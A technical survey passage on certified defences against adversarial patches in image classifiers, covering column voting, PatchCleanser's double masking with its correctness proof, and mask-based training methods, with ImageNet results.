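The small transformer beats ResNet-50 in both studies. Among the large models in the second study, however, a convolutional network with 89 million parameters certifies 6 points more than a transformer with 86 million. ViT-Base differs by almost 10 points between the two columns, more than most of the gaps between architectures, so how the network learns to classify bands matters at least as much as whether it uses attention. Transformers are not always faster. Chen and colleagues did not drop hidden tokens in their plain transformers, and ViT-Small took 87 seconds per batch, compared to 69 for ResNet-50. ViT-Base was still much faster than ResNeXt-101, at 137 seconds compared to 568.

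### Choosing the width and shape of the visible part

A wider band makes each vote more accurate but exposes more votes. On ImageNet, these effects nearly cancel out. Salman and colleagues took the base model trained on 19-pixel bands and tested it with 37-pixel bands. The exposed votes increased from 50 to 68 and the required lead from 100 to 136, but certified accuracy stayed at 38% and clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%. The wider bands contain more tokens, so the time per batch almost doubled. On CIFAR-10, the best width was 4 of 32 pixels, and certified accuracy dropped steeply with wider bands.

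Dropping tokens and skipping positions also made it practical to test square blocks on ImageNet. A 75-pixel block contains 5,625 pixels, more than the 4,256 in a 19-pixel band. A 32-pixel patch touches (32 + 75 − 1)² = 11,236 of the 50,176 block positions, or 22%, the same share as for the band. Yet when Salman and colleagues searched over block sizes and strides, the base model certified up to 5 points fewer images with blocks than with bands. This may be because a full-height band crosses the main object at many of its positions, whereas many blocks contain only background.

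The voting procedure can use the same 224 votes to certify an image against different patch sizes, and the size of the lead determines which ones it certifies. With 19-pixel bands, the base model certifies 43.8% of the images for a 1% patch, 38.3% for 2% and 34.3% for 3%. PatchGuard's masking window requires the defender to fix a patch size in advance, so a model with a window for 2% patches certifies no images at 3%.

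### Training on fragments

Most pre-trained networks learned mainly from complete pictures, so a 19-pixel band is an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues therefore started from a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained without labels to reconstruct pictures from a small selection of their squares. Its main part receives only the visible tokens during this training, as it does later when classifying a band.

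For recovery, ViP changes nothing else. It uses the same bands, the same lead condition and the same 30 rounds of fine-tuning as smoothed ViT, which makes the effect of the starting point easy to read. (ViP also has a mode that raises an alarm instead of correcting the answer.) The results for a 32-pixel patch, with every band position in use, were:

| Band width | Certified, ordinary pre-training | Certified, masked autoencoder | Clean, masked autoencoder |
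|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 38.3% | 40.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 pixels | 38.8% | 40.9% | 72.5% |
| 37 pixels | 38.2% | 40.4% | 75.8% |

The gain is about 2 points at every width. The masked autoencoder also classifies complete pictures better (83.7% clean accuracy versus 81.9%), so the gain may not come from practice with fragments. Doubling the fine-tuning to 60 rounds added another point. A larger model helped more. With 19-pixel bands and a stride of 5, the large version reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 45.4% certified robust accuracy, and the certified figure was nearly 6 points above the base version's at the same stride.

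Chen and colleagues built reconstruction into the fine-tuning itself. Their model, ECViT, learns to classify a band and to fill in its surroundings at the same time. Recovering a whole picture from a narrow band would be too difficult at first, so the visible part shrinks over three stages:

| Stage | Visible part of the image | Part to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 60% | the whole image |
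| 2 | 30% | 60%, centred on the visible band |
| 3 | one band of the final width | 30%, centred on the visible band |

They call this progressive smoothed image modelling. In each stage, training minimises

classification error + 1,000 × reconstruction error.

The transformer has to predict one target per square instead of reconstructing the pixels directly. A second, pre-trained network computes these targets from the original picture. For this second network, Chen and colleagues tried a variational autoencoder, which compresses pictures into short codes, and an ordinary vision transformer. With 37-pixel bands, certified robust accuracy was 41.7% with the autoencoder and 40.8% with the vision transformer.

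A final round of fine-tuning follows the three stages. The complete ECViT reaches 78.58% clean accuracy and 41.70% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. With the same total amount of training, going from one stage to two raised certified accuracy from 38.8% to 40.7%.

How much ECViT improves on plain column voting depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues' own ViT-Base certified 31.9% with 37-pixel bands, almost 10 points less than ECViT. The corresponding model of Salman and colleagues certified 38.2%, only 3.5 points less. For the small transformer, ECViT gained only 1.7 points over Chen and colleagues' own baseline. The training method therefore probably adds closer to 2 or 3 points than to 10. But ECViT's clean accuracy is more than 5 points higher than the corresponding smoothed ViT's.

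### Several bands in one pass

Token dropping makes each pass very short, but the defence still needs many of them. ECViT combines them using what Chen and colleagues call isolated band unit self-attention. With 37-pixel bands, 7 adjacent windows cover the image (the last one is incomplete or continues at the other edge). The network processes all 7 in one pass but computes attention separately within each window. The windows move by one pixel between passes, so 37 passes cover every position. This reduces the number of passes from the width of the image to the width of the band.

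The ViT-Base without this change took 137 seconds for 1,024 images, while ECViT took 40.5 seconds with 37-pixel bands and 16.6 seconds with 19-pixel bands. Most of this speedup comes from skipping blank squares, as in smoothed ViT. Grouping the windows gives the graphics processor fewer, larger jobs but does not reduce the number of visible tokens.

When several bands share a forward pass, the implementation must keep them completely separate, or the certificate no longer holds. This requirement affects four parts of the network.

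Ordinary attention links every pair of tokens, so the program must either run attention separately for each band or set the scores between tokens of different bands to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. Training the network to prefer nearby tokens is not enough, because if even one token of a clean band attends to the patch in the first layer, the patch can affect all the other tokens of that band in the second.

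An ordinary vision transformer has only one class token. If that token attended to all seven windows, it would collect information from the patch and pass it to every band in the next layer. Each band therefore needs its own class token, or a classification step that uses only that band's tokens.

**Averages and scales.** Layer normalisation, the usual kind in vision transformers, is harmless because it rescales each token using only that token's own values. Constants fixed in training, such as the position codes, are also harmless. Quantities calculated from the whole image or from several bands at once are a problem, because an attacker who fills the patch with white pixels would shift them and thereby affect every vote. These include a brightness correction based on the full picture, batch normalisation statistics from the current batch, and a common scale for rounding numbers to fewer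 bits.

A 19-pixel band rarely ends at the edge of a 16-pixel square. Smoothed ViT hides the pixels outside the band before creating the tokens, so a token at the band's edge contains only pixels from the band. If a program instead created the tokens from the full picture and kept every token the band touches, each vote would depend on complete squares. A 32-pixel patch can touch 3 columns of squares, or 48 pixels, so it could affect 48 + 19 − 1 = 66 votes instead of 50. If the program still required a lead of only 100 votes, it would issue false certificates.

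A simple test can find many of these mistakes. The operator fills a patch-sized region with different random pixels and checks that the scores of all bands that do not overlap the region stay the same. If those scores change by more than hardware rounding error, information is leaking. Passing the test does not prove robustness, because the proof depends on how the program computes its votes.

### What the votes still cost

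Even the best of these models certify only slightly more than half of the images they classify correctly. ECViT loses little clean accuracy but needs a large majority to certify an image. With 37-pixel bands, the winning class must lead by more than 136 of the 224 votes. If each band has one vote and only two classes receive votes, the winner needs 181 votes, or 81%. Many images don't produce such a majority because the object fills only part of the width. Salman and colleagues point out that clean accuracy may also suffer if the decisive evidence lies in a small region, since most bands miss it.

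The required lead also limits the patch size. With 19-pixel bands, no image can pass the basic test once the patch is 94 pixels wide, because 2 × (94 + 19 − 1) equals the total of 224 votes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CostCert, a defence that uses a base-size vision transformer, in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. CostCert proves only that the correct label stays among the top k answers, but this weaker guarantee is useful for a product search that displays several results.

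Earlier certificates of this kind compared the correct class with each rival separately, as though the attacker could give all the exposed votes to every rival at once. CostCert counts each exposed vote only once. In an example from the paper, a patch controls 3 votes. Outside the patch, Panda has 6 votes and Dog and Cat have 4 each. Either rival alone could reach 7, so separate comparisons can't rule out Panda falling to third place. But the attacker would need 4 votes to raise both rivals to at least 6, so Panda stays in the top two. For a 96-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues report up to 57.3% certified accuracy with this method, where PatchGuard's analysis certifies nothing. For the single best answer (k = 1), CostCert's condition is the same as BagCert's position-by-position check, so it brings no improvement.

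Newer backbones have hardly raised the share of certified top answers. For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists 38.3% for smoothed ViT, 41.4% for ViP and 41.2% for VOT. VOT, a voting variant from *CrossCert* (2024), ran on a transformer with local attention in this test and had a clean accuracy of 71.4%. ViP's large model, which *MRCert* does not list, is higher than all three at 45.4%.

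Unlike most other defences, voting can certify an image that may already contain a patch. Suppose an incoming image has at most one patch, so that it differs from the original only within one patch-sized region. If the winning class has a large enough lead, no change within such a region can alter the answer, including the change that would restore the original. The defended model would therefore have given the same answer for the clean image. The operator can run this check without a label, but the answer can still be wrong if the model misclassifies the clean image.

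This guarantee is hard to obtain when an attack has taken place, because the attacked image must keep a large lead after the patch has changed some votes. With 19-pixel bands, an attack can shrink the lead by 100, and the remaining lead must still exceed 100. Under the basic condition, the clean image would therefore need a lead of more than 200 out of 224 votes. In *MRCert*, only 12.1% of the ImageNet images qualified with VOT for a 32-pixel patch, and 30.5% for a 16-pixel patch.

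In the same comparison, hiding a small part of the image worked better than hiding nearly all of it for ordinary certificates on clean test images. For the 32-pixel patch, PatchCURE, which uses masks, reached 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified robust accuracy, 10 and 12 percentage points higher than VOT's.

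## Wrapping any classifier with image masks

PatchCleanser masks one square of the image at a time and shows the network everything else, whereas column voting shows it only one narrow band. An ordinary classifier can usually still recognise a photograph with a square missing. If the mask covers the attacker's whole patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the network gives the same answer for both.

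The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they try masks all over the image. At least one mask hides the patch, but the defender can't tell which. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xiang and Mittal illustrate the problem with a photograph of a dog. Depending on the mask, the network labels it a dog, a cat or a fox, and the defender has to decide which label to trust.

A majority vote does not solve this. In the running example with 36 masks, about 95% of patch positions lie fully under only one mask, so a patch at any of those positions can influence the other 35 predictions. In column voting, a patch of the same size could affect only 50 of 224 votes. Trusting the one prediction that disagrees is also unsafe, because an attacker can design a patch that produces several different wrong labels, and on a clean image the disagreeing prediction may come from a mask that hides the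 object. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, therefore uses disagreement only to raise an alarm. PatchCleanser recovers the label by adding a second round of masks.

### A set of masks that hides every patch

A set of masks M is a covering mask set if every allowed patch b in ℛ is completely hidden by at least one mask m in M. Like the patch grid b, a mask m is a grid of zeros and ones, with 0 for hidden pixels. The mask hides the patch if m is 0 wherever b is 0.

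The required mask size follows from a single axis. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, the masks are m pixels wide, and a new mask starts every s pixels. The first mask covers pixels 0 to m − 1, and the next one starts at pixel s. The hardest patch for the first mask starts at pixel s − 1, just too early for the next mask, and ends at pixel s + p − 2. The first mask has to reach that far, so m − 1 must be at least s + p − 2. The smallest sufficient mask therefore has the width

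m = p + s − 1.

A mask of this width hides every patch that starts at any of s neighbouring pixels. On an image n pixels wide, the patch has n − p + 1 possible starting pixels. If the defender can afford k masks along the axis, the stride has to be

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉.

A 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image can start at any of 193 pixels along each axis. With six masks per axis, the stride is 193 / 6, rounded up to 33, and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it stays within the image.

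| Mask starts at pixel | Hides every patch that starts at pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 32 |
| 33 | 33 to 65 |
| 66 | 66 to 98 |
| 99 | 99 to 131 |
| 132 | 132 to 164 |
| 160 | 160 to 192 |

In two dimensions, the defence combines each of the six horizontal positions with each of the six vertical ones, which gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels. For example, a patch whose upper left corner is at column 100 and row 40 lies under the mask that starts at column 99 and row 33. Each mask hides 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. The extra area allows 36 masks to cover all 37,249 patch positions, which would otherwise need one mask each.

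### Two rounds of masks

Double masking, the procedure that Xiang and colleagues introduce in *PatchCleanser*, works as follows:

1. Put each mask on the image in turn and record the network's answer. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label, the majority. Every mask that led to a different label is a disagreer.
3. Take a disagreer, keep its mask on the image and add each mask of the set as a second mask. If all of these answers agree, return the disagreer's label. If they don't, discard this disagreer and try the next one.
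4. If every disagreer fails, return the majority label.

The procedure can therefore end in agreement, with a confirmed disagreer, or with the majority label. The second masks in step 3 include the disagreer's own mask, and applying that mask again changes nothing. One of the answers is always the disagreer's own label, so if the answers all agree, they agree on that label.

The second round tests whether the mask that produced the disagreeing prediction hides the patch. If it does, the second masks only cover more of a clean image, and the prediction usually stays the same. If it doesn't, at least one of the second masks hides the patch, and the prediction usually changes.

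Suppose the covering set has only four masks, A, B, C and D, and the photograph shows a dog. On the clean image, the network predicts "dog" under all four masks, and the procedure returns "dog" after four passes.

Now an attacker adds a patch that only mask B hides. The network answers cat under A, dog under B, cat under C and fox under D. The majority is cat, and the disagreers are B and D. The second round gives these answers:

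| Mask kept on the image | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | cat | dog | fox | fox |
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog |

With mask D on the image, adding mask B hides the patch and changes the answer to dog. The answers differ, so the procedure discards fox. With mask B on the image, all four answers are dog, so the procedure returns dog, even though three of the four first-round answers were wrong.

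A weaker patch might fool the network only when mask D also hides the dog's head. In the first round, the network then predicts dog under A, B and C and fox under D. Adding B to D hides the patch, and the network predicts dog. Because this label differs from fox, the procedure discards fox and returns the majority label, dog.

Double masking can also misclassify a clean image. Suppose the dog is small and mask C hides it completely, leaving only a sofa. The network predicts sofa under C alone and with every second mask added. The procedure then returns sofa, although the network predicted dog under the other three masks. Such mistakes can lower the defended model's clean accuracy, but requiring all second-round predictions to agree makes them less common.

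### Why a certified image cannot get a wrong answer

The certification procedure looks only at the clean image and its correct label y. Writing F for the network, it checks that

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

Xiang and colleagues call this condition two-mask correctness. It includes the case where m₀ and m₁ are the same mask, so the network must also be correct under each mask on its own. If M is covering and the condition holds, double masking returns y for every image in A(x).

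The proof starts from any attacked image x′ and a mask h that hides its patch. Such a mask exists because the set is covering. The attacked image and the clean one differ only inside the patch, and h removes all of those pixels, so

x′ ⊙ h = x ⊙ h.

The two pictures are identical and stay identical under any second mask. Two-mask correctness therefore guarantees that the network predicts y whenever h is on the attacked image, alone or with another mask. We still need to check the three ways the procedure can end.

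If all the first-round answers agree, they are all y, because one of them comes from h and is y.

Suppose the procedure returns the label of a confirmed disagreer. All the answers in that disagreer's second round agree, and one of them used h as the second mask. That answer is y, so the returned label is also y, even if the disagreer's own mask leaves the patch visible.

Suppose, finally, that the procedure returns the majority label and that this label is wrong. The answer under h is y, which differs from the majority, so h is a disagreer. The procedure must have tested h, because it returns the majority label only after every disagreer has failed. But with h on the image, every second mask gives y, so h would have passed and the procedure would have returned y. This is a contradiction, so the majority label must be y. (The printed proof in *PatchCleanser* refers to the majority case at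 this last step, where it should refer to the confirmed disagreer.)

The proof does not depend on how many first-round answers the attacker controls, the order in which the procedure tests the disagreers, or which label it treats as the majority in a tie, so knowing these details does not help an attacker.

On a certified clean image, the first round of double masking always ends in agreement, because the network is correct under each mask applied alone. A network could misclassify the unmasked image and still satisfy two-mask correctness, since double masking never runs the network on that image.

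### What "any classifier" means

The proof's only assumption about the network is that it gives identical masked images the same answer. The proof does not rely on layers, receptive fields, attention or class scores, so it applies to ResNets, vision transformers and classifiers that return only a label. According to Xiang and colleagues, adding another classifier to their program requires only its trained weights and an entry in a setup file. *PatchCleanser* covers classifiers that give each image one label, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) reuses double masking for classifiers that give an image several labels.

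A real program can give different answers for identical pictures. Layers that switch off random features during training must be inactive when the defence runs. As in column voting, batch normalisation must not use averages from the current batch. The published program runs the network in evaluation mode, which turns off the random layers and uses fixed averages. Rounding still differs slightly between graphics processors, but Xiang and colleagues expect this to change the reported accuracies by less than 0.1%.

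The order of the image processing steps matters for the same reason. Any step after masking counts as part of the network and cannot invalidate the proof. A step before masking can spread the patch, as when resizing blends the colours at the patch's edge into neighbouring pixels, so the defender must choose p based on the size of the affected area in the image being masked.

The proof holds for any mask colour, as long as each mask always looks the same. The published program sets hidden pixels to zero after normalising the colours, so masks are roughly the average colour of the training images instead of black. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group (2021), which maintains the program, warns that networks differ in the colour normalisation constants they use. The wrong constants may hardly affect accuracy on clean images but can greatly change robustness.

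The certificate is valid for any classifier, but the number of certified images depends on the classifier. A program that labels every picture "hamster" satisfies two-mask correctness on all hamster photographs, so its certificates are valid but cover only one class in a thousand. A network that classifies every complete photograph correctly but fails whenever a mask hides part of it has perfect accuracy without the defence and no certified images with it. Real networks fall between these extremes. For the same patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 53.0% of the images with a ResNet and 62.1% with a vision transformer.

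### Counting the passes

In deployment, the first round takes 36 passes through the network, and each disagreer that the procedure tests adds another 36. An image with two disagreers thus needs at most 108 passes. The worst case is 35 disagreers, which gives

36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes.

Applying two masks in either order gives the same picture, so many of these passes repeat earlier ones. The 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks make 666 distinct pictures, so a program that stores its answers never needs more than 666 passes.

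An attacker cannot change the answer on a certified image but can slow the program down by causing disagreement. An operator with a strict time limit should therefore plan for the worst case, not the average clean image. On clean images, the undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, and the defended model took 672.4, about 40 times as long. Using fewer masks would reduce the time, but each mask would have to be larger.

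The program has to check all 666 pictures to certify an image, but it could stop early if it finds a wrong answer. The Princeton group's program instead runs the network on all of them and saves the answers, so it can replay double masking on the clean image without running the network again. A single run therefore gives both clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy. This takes 33.3 million passes through the network for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Xiang and colleagues estimate that each of their experiments takes between three hours and two days.

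*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) claims that one round of masks is enough, and reports 75.5% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them hide the patch wherever it is. If the classifier's answers on the masked copies disagree, the rule returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if there is none. The paper's theorems establish that enough masks hide the patch, but not that the rule withstands an attacker who influences all the other answers. Suppose k is 6 and six masks hide the patch, so six answers are correctly dog. If one more copy also gives dog and many others give cat, no label appears exactly six times, and the rule returns cat because it is the most common. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's figure unless a further proof excludes such cases.

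### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment in *PatchCleanser* uses ViT-B/16, the base-size vision transformer that divides images into 16-pixel squares. Without a defence, it classifies 84.8% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. With 36 masks against a patch covering 2% of the image, clean accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, to 83.9%, and certified robust accuracy is 62.1%.

PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 14.6 points higher than that of smoothed ViT with 19-pixel bands, and its certified accuracy was 23.8 points higher. Smoothed ViT applies column voting to a base-size vision transformer. Differences in training may account for some of these gains. PatchCleanser also certifies a larger share of images than PatchGuard classified correctly without an attack.

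Xiang and colleagues got the 62.1% result after further training the network on pictures with two randomly placed squares hidden. With the original public weights, PatchCleanser still reached 83.6% clean accuracy and 59.4% certified robust accuracy. The 59.4% figure is more relevant to someone who cannot retrain the network.

*PatchCleanser* appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, where independent evaluators examine the code behind accepted papers. Xiang and colleagues report that their code earned every available badge, including the one for reproduced results.

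On ImageNette, the vision transformer reached 99.6% clean accuracy and 96.4% certified robust accuracy for the same patch. PatchGuard had certified 86.7%, so the two defences are much closer than on the full ImageNet.

Larger patches need larger masks. In the next table, the number of masks stays at 36 and the mask sizes come from the formulas above. The fourth column gives the largest share of the image that two masks can hide together.

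| Patch | Share of the image | Mask | Hidden by two masks | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 64 × 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 90 × 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 130 × 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

Certified accuracy drops steeply because the network must classify each image correctly even when two masks hide most of it. Surprisingly, it still does so for a fifth of the images with a 112-pixel patch.

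Clean accuracy drops much more slowly and is still above 80% for the 112-pixel patch. The defended model labels a clean image correctly if most single masks give the right label and no disagreer passes its second round, even if some pairs of masks give a wrong label. For a patch of 192 by 192 pixels, however, each mask is 197 pixels wide and hides 77% of the image, always including the centre, and clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

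### Images that miss the certificate

An image fails if the classifier mislabels even one of its 666 masked copies. If the answers were independent and each had a 99.9% chance of being right, only about 51% of images would pass. But the answers are closely related because the masked copies share most of their pixels, and images tend to fail because two masks hide something essential.

Xiang and colleagues measured object size using ImageNet's bounding boxes and found that certified robust accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. Some objects are so small that a 32-pixel patch can cover them entirely, and then no defence can recover the label from the object itself.

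The results also vary between classes, and object size explains only part of the difference. PatchCleanser certified every test image of African hunting dogs, hamsters, rapeseed and yellow lady's slippers. It certified only two of 50 images (4%) each for Appenzellers, a breed of dog, and screens. Both resemble other ImageNet classes, such as other Swiss mountain dogs and computer monitors, so two masks may hide the few details that distinguish them. Operators who depend on particular classes should measure certified accuracy for each one, because a class can have almost no protection even though overall certified accuracy is 62.1%.

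To see how much the certified figure might underestimate the defence, Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They designed the patches against the undefended vision transformer and then tested them on both models:

| Model | One random location, 100 steps | Ten random locations, 200 steps | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 77.2% | 69.9% | 63.6% |

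The first two result columns show accuracy under attack, and each step is one round of adjusting the patch. PatchCleanser's worst-case accuracy on these images must be between 63.6% and 69.9%.

It is probably close to the lower end, because these attacks did not take double masking into account. The Princeton group describes how an attack could do so. The attacker finds two masks that together make the network misclassify the clean image, and places the patch where one of them hides it. That mask can then no longer confirm the correct label, because its second round contains a wrong answer. The attacker then adjusts the patch until most of the first-round answers agree on a wrong label. The group expects this to be fairly easy, because an effective patch usually still works when a mask hides another part of the image. It has not published such an attack, so this expectation is a judgement,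 but an operator should treat images without a certificate as unprotected.

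## Choosing and training the network to be wrapped

The double-masking proof holds for every network, but an image is certified only if the network correctly labels all 666 masked copies. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, without hiding any part of the training images. With PatchCleanser, this network labelled 96.6% of the clean test images correctly but certified only 0.9% of them. When they fine-tuned it on images with random squares hidden, clean accuracy hardly changed (96.9%), but certified robust accuracy rose to 65.3%.

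### Three networks in the same wrapper

Xiang and colleagues compared three networks on ImageNet, using 36 masks and a 32-pixel patch for each. ResNetV2-50 is a revised ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 is the base-size vision transformer. Like ViT-B/16, ResMLP-S24 divides the image into squares, but it mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention. All three had been trained on images with square regions covered.

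| Network | Accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Share of correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 65% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 74% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 68% |

The wrapper lowers each network's clean accuracy by less than one point. The transformer leads the ResNet by 2.3 points in clean accuracy but by 9.1 points in certified accuracy. Its certified lead is 8 points for patches covering 1% of the image and 9 points for patches covering 3%. ResMLP certifies slightly more images than the ResNet, although it classifies fewer correctly.

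The gap in certified accuracy is wider because an image loses its certificate if the network misclassifies it under even one pair of masks, but such an error often leaves the prediction on the clean image unchanged. A network that fails on only a few masked copies per image can therefore have high clean accuracy and very low certified accuracy.

### Where the transformer's lead comes from

Xiang and colleagues believe the transformer does better because it tolerates hidden pixels better. They cite earlier research for this but do not test it separately. Two-mask correctness measures that tolerance, so the explanation is true almost by definition. It does not show whether the tolerance comes from the architecture, the size of the network or its training.

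With public weights, before any training on masked images, the ResNet certified 41.6% of the images, ResMLP 53.1% and the transformer 59.4%, which suggests that architecture matters. Attention can't explain the whole gap, because ResMLP has no attention and still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the ResNet. Both ResMLP and the transformer divide the image into squares before mixing any information between them, which may limit how far the edge of a mask disturbs the visible parts.

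However, a transformer does not automatically tolerate masks. After fine-tuning on SVHN without hidden squares, ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 96.3% but certified only 18.4% of images.

Size is another possible explanation, since ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network of about 29 million parameters that modernises the ResNet design with ideas from vision transformers. With the same masks and the same type of training, ResNetV2-50 certified 54.3%, ConvNeXt-Tiny 58.3% and ViT-B/16 61.2%. ConvNeXt-Tiny thus closed more than half of the gap between ResNetV2-50 and ViT-B/16, despite being close to ResNet-50 in size. However, its public weights came from training on a larger image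 collection than ImageNet, so its design may not account for all of the improvement.

A larger transformer certifies more images. *PATCHCURE* compares a base-size model with 12 attention layers and a large one with 24, using a faster variant of the defence that masks features instead of pixels. The large model had higher clean accuracy (80.3% versus 78.3%) and certified accuracy (47.7% versus 44.2%), but processed less than a third as many images per second.

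### Practising with random squares

An owner who can't retrain the network has to use the public weights. For an owner who can, the simplest option is Random Cutout, which hides two squares of 128 by 128 pixels in each training image. The squares are placed at random and can extend past the edge of the image. Each has four times the area of the 64-pixel masks that the defence uses against a 32-pixel patch. Xiang and colleagues fine-tune for ten rounds, and hiding the squares adds very little computation.

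On ImageNet, Random Cutout raised certified accuracy by 11.4 points for the ResNet, 2.7 for the transformer and 0.7 for ResMLP. Clean accuracy changed by at most half a point. Xiang and colleagues partly attribute the two small gains to the difficulty of training on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 77.5% to 89.1% for the transformer and from 39.4% to 78.8% for the ResNet.

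### Searching for the worst pair of masks

Random square masks often cover unimportant parts of a picture. Saha and colleagues noticed that networks trained with them still misclassified some double-masked images in which the object was recognisable. These errors looked avoidable, though training may not help when two masks hide the object completely.

Their method, Greedy Cutout, therefore trains the network on pairs of masks that cause it particular difficulty. It measures difficulty by the classification loss,

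−log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and 2.3 if p is 0.1. Finding the pair with the highest loss would take 666 passes per training image, and the search would have to start again whenever the network changed. The basic version of Greedy Cutout searches in two rounds:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks alone and keep the one with the highest loss.
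2. Leave that mask on the image, add each of the other 35 and again keep the one with the highest loss.

This takes 36 + 35 = 71 passes. The network then trains on the image with both masks and its correct label.

The search can miss the worst pair of masks. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its body, hiding only one of them barely increases the loss, so the first round may choose a mask that covers neither, even though hiding both would increase the loss most.

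A faster version combines two mask sizes. For a patch 39 pixels wide, which covers 3% of the image, the formulas for a covering set give either 36 masks 69 pixels wide or 9 masks 100 pixels wide. Four neighbouring small masks exactly cover one large mask. In the first round, the search tries the 9 large masks, then only the 4 small ones that cover the worst large mask. The second round repeats this with the worst small mask already on the image. Each round takes 13 passes, so the two rounds take 26. The network then trains on two versions of the image, one with two large masks and one with two small masks.

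Even this version takes a lot of computation. Ten rounds over ImageNet's 1.3 million training images require about 340 million passes for the search alone, roughly ten times as many as certifying the whole validation set. The owner runs the search only once, because it is not part of the deployed defence.

### What each kind of training adds

The next table shows results for a 2% patch and 36 masks on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified robust accuracy.

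| Training | ResNetV2-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights (Xiang and colleagues) | 81.1% / 41.6% | 83.6% / 59.4% | not reported |
| Random Cutout (Xiang and colleagues) | 81.6% / 53.0% | 83.9% / 62.1% | not reported |
| Random Cutout (Saha and colleagues) | 81.2% / 54.3% | 83.2% / 61.2% | 82.2% / 58.3% |
| Random masks from the defence's own sets | 81.6% / 53.1% | 83.4% / 60.5% | 82.3% / 57.1% |
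| Greedy Cutout, two mask sizes | 80.9% / 58.9% | 82.0% / 63.1% | 81.1% / 61.8% |

Greedy Cutout improved certified accuracy over Saha and colleagues' own Random Cutout runs by 4.6 points for the ResNet, 1.9 for the transformer and 3.5 for ConvNeXt. The improvement comes from choosing difficult masks, since training on randomly picked masks of the right size and position gave slightly worse results than Random Cutout.

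Training with Greedy Cutout cuts the transformer's lead over the ResNet from 17.8 points with public weights to 4.2. A ResNet can therefore learn much of the tolerance that the transformer already has on ImageNet. The choice of network matters much more for an owner who cannot retrain.

Greedy Cutout also lowers clean accuracy, by 0.3 points for the ResNet and by more than a point for the other two. Some of the worst pairs hide the whole object, so the network may partly learn to guess from the background. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the patch size. The following table gives the transformer's results with 36 masks:

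| Patch | Change in clean accuracy | Change in certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 2% | −1.2 points | +1.9 points |
| 3% | −1.1 points | +4.2 points |

The gain may be largest at 3% because the search uses masks designed for that patch size. For a 1% patch, the transformer loses more clean accuracy than it gains in certified accuracy, so Random Cutout is probably the better choice. ConvNeXt-Tiny gains 3.4 points at that size and reaches 66.5%, slightly more than the transformer's 65.6%.

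Saha and colleagues also compared ways of finding difficult masks, using the ResNet and a 3% patch. Random masks from the defence's sets gave 50.3% certified accuracy. Placing the masks with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence the network's answer, gave 51.1%. The 26-pass search gave 56.6% and the 71-pass search 57.6%. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM does worse than the searches because it ignores how the masks' own edges affect the network. For the transformer, the 26-pass search gave 62.3% and the 71-pass search 63.8%.

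Searching every pair of masks brought little further benefit over the greedy search where it was feasible. With the ResNet trained on only the nine large masks, the exhaustive search gave 54.9% certified accuracy with 36 masks, and the greedy search gave 55.0%. The 666-pass search was not run on ImageNet. The improvement also carried over to defences with 16 or 25 masks, which the network had not seen in training, so the operator can change the number of masks without retraining.

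Figures for Greedy Cutout may differ in later papers. For a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues list 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy, while the original table has 82.0% and 63.1%.

### Pretraining data and masked autoencoders

The 62.1% result for ViT-B/16 relies on pretraining with ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues retested PatchCleanser without the additional data, starting from a masked autoencoder and using only the ordinary ImageNet. They obtained 82.5% clean accuracy and 61.1% certified robust accuracy, and attribute the slightly higher original figures to the additional data.

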